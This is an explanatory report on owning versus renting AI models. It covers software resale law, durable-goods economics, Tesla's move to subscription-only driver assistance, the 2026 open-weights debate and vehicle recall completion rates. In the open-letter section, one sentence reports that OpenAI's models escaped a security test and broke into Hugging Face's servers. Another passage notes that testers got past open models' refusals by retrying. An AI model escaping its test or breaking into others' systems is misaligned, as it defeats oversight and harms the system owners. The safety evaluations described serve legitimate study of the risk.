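Two years later, the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, decided a similar dispute the other way in *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012). Oracle let customers download its database software for free and sold them a licence to use it. The licence had no time limit, but its terms barred customers from transferring it. A German company, UsedSoft, bought licences that Oracle's customers no longer needed and resold them. Oracle argued that it had never sold any copies, because the download was free and the fee paid only for permission to use the software.

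The court treated the download and the licence as a single transaction, because a copy is useless to someone who may not run it. It held that a customer had bought the copy if they paid a fee corresponding to its economic value and could use it for an unlimited period. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, suppliers could escape the rule by calling a sale a licence. They saw no economic difference between selling a program on a disc and as a download. Oracle therefore could not prevent resale, even though its contracts forbade it.

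The ruling requires anyone who resells a copy to make their own unusable. It also bars a customer with a licence for more users than it needs from splitting the licence and selling the surplus, which was part of UsedSoft's business. *EU Court of Justice Rules First Sale Doctrine Applies to Software Downloads* (2012), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, adds that the first sale must take place within the European Union and that suppliers may use product keys to check that the seller's copy no longer works.

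### A model delivered as a file

Suppose a developer gives a hospital a file of weights for a single payment, with no time limit on its use. The contract calls the deal a licence, forbids the hospital to pass the file on, and restricts how it may use the model. Under *Vernor*, the hospital is a licensee. If it breaks the terms and the developer ends the licence, it has to stop running the model, because loading the weights into memory makes a copy. Under *UsedSoft*, the hospital owns its copy. It could keep using the model, or sell the copy to another hospital and delete the model from its own systems.

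Two doubts complicate this comparison. In *UsedSoft*, the court interpreted a directive on computer programs and left open whether buyers may also resell downloads of other kinds of work. A developer could argue that weights are data that a program uses rather than a program. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training process produces them rather than a human author. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely mainly on contracts and trade secrets, and might find it hard to stop an American reseller who, like Vernor, had never signed a contract with the developer.

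A developer can also easily avoid the European ruling. The ruling depends on the customer's right to use the copy indefinitely, so a year-by-year licence is probably not a sale. If the developer hosts the model, the customer has no copy to resell. Internet Cases' *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a legal blog post published on the day of the American decision, questioned how much first sale would matter as software moved to the cloud.

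Even a clear legal victory may not be enough for the hospital to keep using the model. If the model needs a new key from the developer every month, it will not start without one, even if the hospital owns it.

### Why suppliers prefer to rent

Companies also have commercial reasons to rent out their products. One is that a company selling something durable competes with its own past sales, as Ronald Coase pointed out in 1972. Customers come back for more bread, but, as *The Durapolist Puzzle* (2004) explains, a durable product can serve its buyer repeatedly. Once a monopolist has sold to the people willing to pay the most, it is tempted to cut the price for everyone else. Customers who expect this will wait, or refuse to pay the full price at the start. In *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982), Bulow proposed that the company could avoid this problem by renting.

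An example with two periods shows why. A monopolist makes machines that last for both periods and are then worthless. They cost nothing to make, and money in the second period is worth as much as money in the first. In each period, people will pay P = 100 − Q to use a machine, where Q is the number in use.

If the company leases, it can set a new price each period. Its revenue is Q × (100 − Q), which is highest when it leases 50 machines at 50 each. That brings in 2,500 per period, or 5,000 over two periods.

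If it sells, the machines from the first period are still in use in the second. Call the number sold in the first period Q₁. In the second period, the company can do no better than sell (100 − Q₁)/2 more machines, at a price of (100 − Q₁)/2. The first buyers can work this out too. They will pay 100 − Q₁ for the use of a machine in the first period, plus only what a machine will cost in the second, which makes 1.5 × (100 − Q₁) altogether. Total revenue over both periods is therefore

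1.5 × Q₁ × (100 − Q₁) + (100 − Q₁)²/4.

This is highest when Q₁ is 40.

| | First period | Second period | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing | 50 machines at 50 | The same 50 machines at 50 | 5,000 |
| Selling | 40 machines at 90 | 30 more machines at 30 | 4,500 |

The company could also earn 5,000 by selling 50 machines at 100 each and then stopping, if buyers believed that it would stop. But they have no reason to believe this, because after selling 50 machines the company could make another 625 by selling 25 more at 25 each. Buyers who foresaw these later sales would pay only 75 at the start, and the company would earn 4,375 in total.

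Users, unlike the company, do better when the machines are sold. The total value they get from the machines exceeds what they pay by 3,250 if the company sells and by 2,500 if it leases. This helps to explain why regulators have objected to companies that refuse to sell. The economists Beccuti and Moeller note that Bulow's idea can justify, in retrospect, several antitrust rulings against monopolists that only rented out their products.

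The standard finding that a monopolist earns more by renting than by selling depends on its assumptions. EconPort (2006), an online economics handbook, gives this finding but also describes a 1989 model with a limited number of buyers, in which a seller keeps its monopoly power and can earn even more than the usual monopoly profit. *Marketing Channels and the Durable Goods Monopolist* finds that a manufacturer that must use intermediaries does better with one that sells its product than with one that rents it out. This may matter for robots, which could well reach customers through dealers.

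AI developers are also not monopolists, and their models age quickly. Hosted models use costly computing power for every answer, which would be a reason to charge by use even without Coase's argument. Still, a developer that sells models has to compete with its earlier ones, because a customer who owns last year's model and finds it good enough has no need to pay for this year's.

### Tesla stops selling its driver-assistance software

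Until 14 February 2026, American drivers could buy Tesla's AI driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, for $8,000 or subscribe for $99 a month. Tesla then ended the purchase option and kept only the monthly subscription, according to Tesla North's *Last Call* (2026). Despite its name, the system still needs a driver to supervise it.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave no reason for the change. Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026) pointed out that Musk's pay depends partly on meeting growth targets for the business, including 10 million active subscriptions. Coase's argument may also be relevant. The purchase price had reached $15,000 in 2022 and the last buyers paid little more than half of that, so anyone who watched it fall had reason to wait for further cuts. But critics had also said that the system could not yet do enough to justify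 its price, so the cuts may simply reflect what drivers thought it was worth.

Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that customers' reactions were mixed, perhaps because whether they save money depends on how long they keep their cars. At $99 a month, a subscriber takes nearly seven years to spend $8,000. Someone who keeps a car for three years pays about $3,600, much less than before, but an owner who keeps it for ten pays nearly $11,900, if Tesla never raises the fee.

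The change also affects control, because the driver owns the car and its computer but rents some of their features. Permission to use the system lapses when the payments stop, so Tesla no longer has to justify taking away something the driver has bought.

### Faults that stay in place

The main objection to selling AI is that a fault in a customer's copy remains until someone corrects it. A buyer who stays on one version to avoid unwanted changes also misses improvements.

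Supporters of selling reply that a customer can own a copy and pay separately for its maintenance. Oracle's customers did this, and in *UsedSoft* the CJEU held that corrections supplied under a maintenance contract become part of the customer's copy, so the customer keeps them after the contract ends. European law also gives some support to owners who want to do their own repairs. The preamble to the software directive states that a contract may not prohibit people from correcting errors in a program they have lawfully acquired.

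Resale weakens this reply. The court distinguished the copy, which the owner may resell, from the maintenance contract, which is a service. A second-hand buyer could therefore get a model with every correction made before the contract lapsed and the right to run it forever, but would have no right to further patches. The developer may not know who that buyer is. It could ask each new owner to register, as Autodesk did with its serial numbers and activation codes, but some people buy a copy because they don't want the developer to know about them.

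The case for letting owners refuse updates is much weaker when an uncorrected fault mostly harms other people. An owner whose old model sorts their invoices badly suffers the consequences and can judge whether a patch is worth installing. But if strangers can trick a hospital's own model into revealing patients' records, most of the harm falls on the patients, and the hospital may be slow to act.

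A sales contract could require the buyer to install safety corrections but let it refuse any other change. This would work well for a new classifier, which the buyer can add without changing the model. A fault in the weights would be harder to handle, because retraining a model to remove one bad behaviour can alter its answers to unrelated questions. The buyer would then have to choose between keeping a model with a known fault and fully retesting a corrected one.

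## The case for releasing the weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can keep a copy without having to prove they own it. They don't need a contract with the developer or a key that the developer must renew. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls open release the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. Supporters also expect open release to help people who never download a model, because outsiders can check the developer's claims and rivals can offer cheaper services.

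### What people can do with the weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) details the benefits of releasing weights, including for research. Researchers who study how a model works internally need the weights, because a programming interface mostly shows them the model's answers. Hosts' safety filters can also interfere with legitimate work, such as simulating online behavior that includes insults. But researchers also need the training data, which most developers withhold, to learn whether a model picked up a bias from it or had already seen the questions in a test.

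Users can also adapt an open-weight model to purposes its developer never considered. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of languages that commercial developers neglect. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and published on the sharing site Hugging Face by August 2026. The count doesn't show how many of them anyone uses.

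A hospital that runs an open-weight model gets the same privacy as it would with an installed copy, and it does not need the developer to accept it as a customer.

The argument about competition is that start-ups can build on published weights without paying to train a model themselves. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of computing on Nvidia chips, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate cost about $6 million. Start-ups would still need chips, however, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the chip industry.

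They also expect customised models to differ, so a single fault is less likely to disrupt many services at once. Tse and colleagues describe the danger that many products are built on a few open models and inherit the same flaws. Both could happen, because fine-tuning may change how a model answers without removing an underlying weakness.

Finally, nobody can switch off every copy of a model whose weights have been released. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a related benefit in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which is that providers cannot change or retire a model that people already run themselves. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 gave supporters of open release a recent example of what can happen to users of a hosted model.

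### The marginal-risk test

Much of the debate about the dangers turns on a test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond that of closed models or older technology, such as web search. An open model that accurately describes a dangerous virus sounds alarming, but it adds little if Wikipedia has the same description. The test has six steps:

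1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

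Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

Two worked examples gave opposite results. In the first, the use of AI to find security flaws in software, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had free automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find the flaws first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and were unsure that a host would do much better at stopping them, since an attacker and a company's own security staff may make the same request.

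The second example was fake sexual images of real people. These existed before open models, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But people could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned model with others who had no technical skill. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, where no host's filters applied, and there were already victims. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk in this case. They thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, but still worth acting against versions made to produce such images.

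How much risk releasing a model's weights adds depends heavily on what the release is compared with. An open model may add little to what criminals can do with a search engine, but a good deal to what they can do with a closely monitored hosted model. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison, but warn against assuming that a host's safeguards work.

They also say that the test cannot settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits and covers only dangers that someone has thought of. Each release also becomes part of the existing risk against which people judge the next, so a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass while the total risk grew a great deal.

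OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested the model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that dangerous biological work requires, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so on this measure the release added little to what anyone could already download. But the best models, open and closed, were by then within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

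### How the premises have aged

The low rating for software flaws is now outdated. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's ability to find and repair such flaws, a system first reached a high level at finding and confirming them in June 2025. Open-weight models followed within 10 to 14 months.

AISI measured the gap in hacking ability more broadly, and in July 2026 it put open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks. In longer simulated attacks, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

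Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, was stronger still. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company should be harder to attack. In a separate test on flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about half the cases.

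The 2024 rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. This is still partly true, because the strongest models are closed and their developers can offer them to defenders first. AISI describes the lag of a few months as preparation time, but some hospitals and small towns take longer than that to update their computers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes having a capable model from having working protection, and notes that attackers also have more to do, such as choosing targets and keeping their access.

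None of this proves that open models have caused more successful attacks than closed ones would have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the size of that difference as unknown. But open models are no longer poor at finding flaws, so that can't be a reason to rate the risk as low.

### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3's performance alarmed some American officials. The White House accused Moonshot of training it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, and the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter, clearly to discourage the government from banning or limiting open models.

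The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which someone could breach or misuse without outsiders noticing. Three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face's servers.

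The letter bases its case on the history of open-source software, which runs much of the internet and which thousands of volunteers have helped to secure. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can find and correct a fault by reading billions of weights, as a programmer can by reading source code.

The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the following weekend, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and Anthropic was not among them. Many signatories have a commercial interest. Shepard (2026) noted in *Fortune* that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. The letter also commits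 nobody to publish anything, so OpenAI could support it while keeping its best models closed.

### Anthropic's answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or hostile governments, because the ban would probably not cover them.

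Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but not that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared open weights would help attackers more, because someone might make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence took years.

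Alexander found the statement ambiguous, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The testing proposal could be stricter than it looks, because a host whose model fails a test can add classifiers and watch for misuse, but a developer that wants to publish the same model can't rely on either. The same test result might therefore permit a hosted release and rule out an open one. Amodei acknowledged that new training methods could make open models safer, and said that testing should decide the matter.

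### Whether anyone can govern an open model

The most serious objection to open release is that nobody can enforce rules once the weights are out. AISI found that the safeguards in recent open models hardly hindered its testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but usually complied after a few more attempts. Tse and colleagues, who favour openness, accept that one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with thousands. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards by accident. Nobody can make users keep the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated, either.

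One reply is that the largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people would therefore have to use K3 through a company that could watch for abuse. That would keep out casual criminals but not a hostile state, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

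Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that governments should regulate people's conduct and the companies that provide access to models, rather than the weights. He doubts that American law could stop someone from downloading a free file. Putting a Chinese developer on the government's export blacklist, for example, limits what Americans may sell to it but not what they may download from it. His approach suits distillation, where the victim's own servers receive the suspicious requests, but it offers little against someone who runs a model privately.

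Alexander would wait to campaign for a ban on open models, because he expects governments to impose one after the first serious attack and thinks that campaigning before then would fail. But a ban would not remove the copies people already have, so his argument works only if the first attack is small and the models already in circulation are incapable of a much larger one. He admits that AI might improve too fast for a small attack to come first.

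Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay in an AI newsletter that later signed the letter, treats open models' lag behind closed ones as the main protection. If the strongest closed models are always several months ahead, people can learn what those models do and prepare before everyone has something similar. On this view, an open model slightly behind the best is acceptable, but one far ahead of every rival would be a serious risk. But no rule maintains the lag, and it has been shrinking.

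### Dean Ball and the question of investment

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, objected to open weights on economic grounds after K3 appeared. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down. He argued that if customers can get a nearly equal model for little more than the cost of running it, closed developers earn less, investors value them less, and there is less money to train the next model. Ball predicted that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

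Stout replied that private companies have long supplied free software without the state taking over. The free operating system Linux became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made their money from the products around it. He added that free substitutes are little threat if customers will pay extra for the best model, and that losing customers who won't is ordinary competition. This answers the accusation of communism better than the objection about investment. A developer may still hesitate to spend billions on a model if it can charge a premium for only a few months.

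The evidence so far suggests pressure on prices rather than a collapse. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI programming help costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. It concludes that open models compete mainly with the American companies' models, which are only one part of what those companies sell. A company that depends heavily on selling its model could still lose much of its profit.

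Interconnects accepts Ball's prediction and welcomes slower progress at the leading companies, because it would give everyone more time to deal with new abilities while cheap open models spread the existing ones through the economy. Much of this disagreement is about whether AI should advance as fast as possible. Ball was more hopeful about open models in an earlier interview with Interconnects, where he guessed that growing government pressure on AI companies would be "profoundly good" for open models in the long run.

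### Charging for a model that anyone can download

A developer can publish a model's weights and still sell access to it. Xu and colleagues give the example of Alibaba, which lets people download Qwen models and also charges for running them on its cloud service. Customers pay because they would otherwise have to buy or rent the hardware and employ people to maintain it. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot had so many subscribers for Kimi K3 that it stopped accepting new ones within days. They subscribed even though Moonshot had promised to publish the weights later that month. Once the weights are out, other cloud companies can offer the same model, which limits what the developer can charge.

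Xu and colleagues use a two-period model to predict how open a developer will choose to be. They define openness to include the tools, information and rights the developer provides, as well as the weights. A customer adapts the developer's model for its own product, and a rival model arrives in the second period. Greater openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more, but some of the same tools and methods also make it easier to switch to the rival. The customer's experience with the first model discourages switching, because much of that experience would be useless with the rival.

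If that experience matters little, the developer does best to be fully open, charge a high fee and let the customer leave later. If it matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but holds back some information to make leaving harder. If it matters a great deal, the customer will learn enough to want to stay, so the developer charges a low fee and becomes more open again, though not completely.

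A law that required full openness could therefore backfire. A developer that expected to lose the customer anyway would have no reason to keep its early fee low, and the higher fee could discourage people from adapting the model. This problem may disappear if customers can take most of their experience with them.

Some developers have changed their minds about openness. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in 2026 it offered a new model, Muse Spark, only through its own applications and an API. OpenAI moved slightly the other way when it released the open-weight gpt-oss alongside its closed models.

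A developer that sells access to a model and also releases its weights can control only some of the model's use. Alibaba can monitor the customers of its cloud service and close their accounts, but a customer it bans can download the same Qwen model and keep using it.

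## Do repairs reach the products in use? Car and medical device recalls

A supplier's power to patch a product prevents harm only if the patch works and reaches the copies people are using. Car recalls offer unusually good evidence on both points because American carmakers must report how many vehicles they have repaired.

### How a vehicle recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, oversees vehicle recalls. A recall begins when either the manufacturer or the agency decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. Manufacturers start most recalls. NHTSA (2026) reports that it influenced only 102 of the 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, but those 102 covered 14.8 million of the 29.3 million vehicles involved.

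If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to a more thorough engineering analysis. Once a manufacturer decides on a recall, it must follow the steps in NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). It files a report that identifies the vehicles, summarises the danger and explains how it will provide a free remedy. It writes to the owners by first-class post within 60 days. If the remedy isn't ready by then, the manufacturer sends a warning first and a second letter later. It then reports the number of repaired vehicles quarterly for two years, then annually for three more.

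A software update counts as a remedy, even if the manufacturer sends it over the mobile network or wifi (an over-the-air update). The manufacturer still has to file the report and write to the owners, even if their cars already have the new software. Recalls with a full or partial over-the-air remedy covered about 2 million vehicles in 2021 and 6.8 million in 2024, which was 23% of all vehicles recalled that year. The number fell to 4.4 million in 2025. It varies a good deal because it depends on a few very large recalls, and Tesla alone accounted for three-quarters of the 2024 figure.

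GAO, the federal audit office, reported in January 2024 that NHTSA hoped every recalled vehicle would eventually be repaired. NHTSA classes any recall with an over-the-air remedy as high-risk, along with recalls that involve airbags or a risk of death, so it doesn't assume that software alone will achieve this.

### How many vehicles get repaired

NHTSA measures success by the completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that have received the remedy:

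completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise excluded) × 100

Suppose a manufacturer recalls 1,000 cars, and owners have already scrapped 50 of them. If it repairs 570 of the rest, the completion rate is 570 ÷ 950, or 60%. Cars found on inspection to need no repair also count as remedied. Manufacturers supply all these numbers, and NHTSA has little means of checking them.

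By the fifth quarter of reporting, 61% of the vehicles recalled by major car and light truck manufacturers between 2010 and 2022 had received the remedy. The annual rate ranged from 52% for recalls in 2015 to 69% for 2022. The agency's full dataset for these years covers 3,297 recalls and about 336 million vehicles. More recent averages are higher, at 67% for recalls in 2023 and 73.4% for 2024, but they include buses and heavy trucks, so they are not strictly comparable.

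A vehicle's age makes a large difference to whether it gets repaired after a recall. NHTSA usually doesn't know how old each car in a recall is, so it sorts recalls by the age of the oldest vehicle in each.

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Average completion rate, recalls from 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 years | 84.1% |
| 4 to 9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

New cars often go back to a dealer for servicing and warranty repairs, and the dealer knows who bought them. As cars get older, they are resold, and their owners tend to have them serviced elsewhere. The manufacturer may then send a recall notice to someone who sold the car years ago.

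Manufacturers also repair fewer vehicles when the remedy is delayed. They repaired about 67% of the vehicles when a remedy was ready within 60 days, but only about 45% when owners had to wait more than a year. Large recalls seem more likely to be slow. Between 2021 and 2025, 79% of vehicle recalls had a final remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. The age of many cars and a shortage of parts both hampered the recalls of Takata airbags. Mercedes-Benz repaired 12.2% of the vehicles in its Takata recalls, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls.

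Recall completion rates are much lower for products that nobody has to register. NHTSA publishes yearly average rates for tyres, child seats and other equipment, and ten of the twelve averages for 2021 to 2024 were below 30%. The agency's main explanation is that states register vehicles, which gives manufacturers accurate information about who owns them.

### What over-the-air updates change

An over-the-air update avoids most of these obstacles because the manufacturer needs no parts and the owner doesn't have to open a letter or book an appointment. But NHTSA's averages combine dealer repairs with software updates, so the best evidence comes from individual recalls.

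In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with any version of its Autopilot driver-assistance system, some of them from the 2012 model year. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. Tesla sent the fix as an over-the-air software update. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 1,821,966 cars, or 89.7%, had received it by the end of March 2024. The rate reached 98.4% a year later, in the fifth quarter of reporting. The comparable average for the major manufacturers was 61%.

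The remaining cars got the update much more slowly. Tesla reached another 8,643 between March and December 2025, which left 23,728 without the remedy two years after the recall. It reported no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, but some of the two million must have been, so the completion rate among cars still on American roads was probably a little higher than the official 98.8%.

Other Tesla recalls show a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 includes twelve of them, each after eight quarters of reporting. The five largest had completion rates between 96.5% and 99.7%, while the seven smaller ones, each covering at most 16,000 cars, had rates between 69% and 89%. This is probably because Tesla fixed the large ones with software and most of the small ones in workshops. But NHTSA doesn't list the type of remedy, and it warns against comparing recalls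 because parts shortages delay some of them.

### Whether the Autopilot update worked

A completion rate measures how many vehicles received the remedy, and a poor remedy can reach every car. Before the recall, NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. Tesla accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists the five parts of its remedy:

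1. An optional way of switching on Autopilot with a single pull of the control stalk. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering turns off the cruise control too, and the car slows noticeably. Otherwise the car may keep its speed while nobody is steering.
2. Stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways.
3. Closer monitoring just after the driver turns on Autopilot.
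4. A one-week suspension for drivers whose inattention forces the system to switch off three or five times, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera.
5. Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two of the models.

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation. In its *EA22002 Close Resume*, it agreed with Tesla that the old controls and warnings had been insufficient in certain circumstances. It also opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy is adequate. NHTSA's notice opening the query, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost its grip on the road. The other five happened after the driver accidentally turned off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on.

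The single-pull setting was meant to prevent that confusion. But on cars already sold, Tesla left the setting off unless the driver turned it on, and NHTSA's testers found they could change it while driving. A car could therefore count as remedied with this part of the remedy turned off. The testers also compared cars with and without the update while the cabin camera was covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began.

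Twenty crashes do not show that the update failed, since it may have prevented others. To find out whether it did, NHTSA would have to compare crashes per mile with and without the new software, and it asked Tesla for the weekly mileage. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

An update channel also makes it harder to establish what the remedy is. Tesla changed the sensitivity of the third measure after introducing it. It also sent out separate updates, not included in the recall, to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA had raised these problems before the recall and asked why the fixes weren't part of it. An inspector can see that a mechanic has replaced a faulty part, but with software the regulator needs to know which version each car was running on the day it crashed.

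Other updates have caused less trouble. In early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars whose power steering could fail, and changed the software to reduce electrical and mechanical stress on a circuit board. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026. The steering fault was easier to define than Autopilot's, which depends partly on how well a warning holds the driver's attention.

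### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs its own fleet, so it doesn't have to trace owners or persuade anyone to accept an update.

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its taxis driving around a stopped school bus. The bus had its lights flashing and its stop arm out, which means other traffic must wait. Waymo told the agency it had finished updating every affected vehicle by 17 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article based on the agency's own filing. Waymo filed the formal recall 23 days later, on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026).

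The completion rate was 100% before the recall was official, but the taxis continued to pass school buses. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the fault could make a taxi drive past a bus after slowing down or stopping. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

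The update didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. Nearly a year passed between the update and the query, leaving plenty of time for new incidents. Outsiders can't tell whether incidents became rarer without knowing the total number and the distance driven before and after the update.

Waymo's control of its fleet still helps when a repair fails. The company can install a second update as quickly as the first, and in the meantime it can keep its taxis away from school routes or take them off the road. A manufacturer that has sold its cars usually can't do that without the owners' help.

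### Medical devices

NHTSA does not grade recalls by how dangerous the fault is, so it can't tell whether owners who ignore recalls are mostly ignoring minor faults. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, grades recalls in three classes. In Class I, there is a reasonable probability that using the product will cause serious harm or death. In Class II, the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm. In Class III, the product is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

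The FDA also distinguishes corrections from removals. A correction deals with the problem where the device is, for example by repairing it, changing its label or monitoring the patients who use it. A removal takes the device elsewhere, perhaps to repair or destroy it. Both count as recalls, so even a Class I recall may leave every device in place.

This distinction is especially important for implants, since removing one requires an operation that may be more dangerous than the fault. In that case, new software is a much better remedy. But if a clinician has to install it with equipment held near the patient, the patient still has to visit a clinic. Such an update is more like a dealer's repair than an over-the-air update, and it works only if the clinic has the right address and the patient turns up. The manufacturer may also need FDA approval before changing the software.

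Fully correcting software that helps doctors make a diagnosis can also require finding patients who have already been misdiagnosed. Suppose an AI system has been missing small tumours on scans. A hospital could install a corrected version overnight, but patients who had already received a false all-clear would be no safer until a doctor looked at their scans again.

### Speed and completeness: an illustration

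A simple example with invented numbers shows how much harm depends on the speed of a repair and how much on its reach. A company has a million units in use, and unrepaired units cause one fault a day for every 10,000 in use, or 100 faults a day until repairs begin. The repair works perfectly, and the company counts the faults over a year.

If every unit gets the repair after one day, there are 100 faults.

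If 95% of one million units are repaired at an even pace over 30 days, those 950,000 units wait 15 days on average. At one fault per 10,000 unit-days, they cause 950,000 × 15 ÷ 10,000 = 1,425 faults while they wait. The other 50,000 stay unrepaired all year and cause 50,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 1,825 faults.

| Repair | Faults before repair | Faults from units never repaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
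| All units after one day | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95%, evenly over 30 days | 1,425 | 1,825 | 3,250 |
| 65%, evenly over the year | about 11,860 | 12,775 | about 24,600 |
| No repair | 0 | 36,500 | 36,500 |

In the 95% case, more than half of the faults come from the 5% of units that never get the repair. Finishing the repairs in 15 days instead of 30 would prevent about 700 faults, while raising completion from 95% to 98% over the same 30 days would prevent 1,050.

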